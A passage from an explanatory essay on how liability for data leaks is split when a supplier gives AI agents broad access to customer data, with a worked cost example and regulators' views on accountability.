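Suppose a breach with broad access would cost customers a further €2.5 million that nobody repays. At a 4% chance a year, their expected annual loss is €100,000. The supplier still expects to gain €80,000, so it would go ahead even though the arrangement leaves the supplier and its customers worse off overall. With narrow access, if the customers' loss from a breach also fell to a tenth, their expected loss would be €5,000 a year.

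The law only partly corrects this. People whose personal data leaks can claim compensation under the GDPR, but a business customer usually has to rely on its contract. The customer would have to show what leaked and that the supplier was at fault, using records held by the supplier or one of its vendors. The supplier may then try to recover the money from the agent's vendor, whose contract probably limits its liability.

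It is often unclear who in that chain is responsible, which the ICO lists among the new data-protection risks of agents. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a report on a May meeting of more than 400 participants, leaves the division of responsibilities between developers, deployers and users to future work. The six agencies advise companies to state in their own policies who is legally accountable and who owns the risk. Such a policy can establish who answers for a leak inside the supplier, but it doesn't bind the vendor or compensate the customer.

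People who email someone with an agent have the least say in whether it can read their messages. They gain nothing from the faster proposal, and the Data Protection Commission observes that they are unlikely to know an agent can read what they wrote.

A supplier could reduce this imbalance by telling customers which agents read their contracts and by accepting liability for leaks. If it had to repay the whole €2.5 million in the example, broad access would go from an expected gain of €80,000 to an expected loss of €20,000, so the supplier would have its own reason to choose narrow access.
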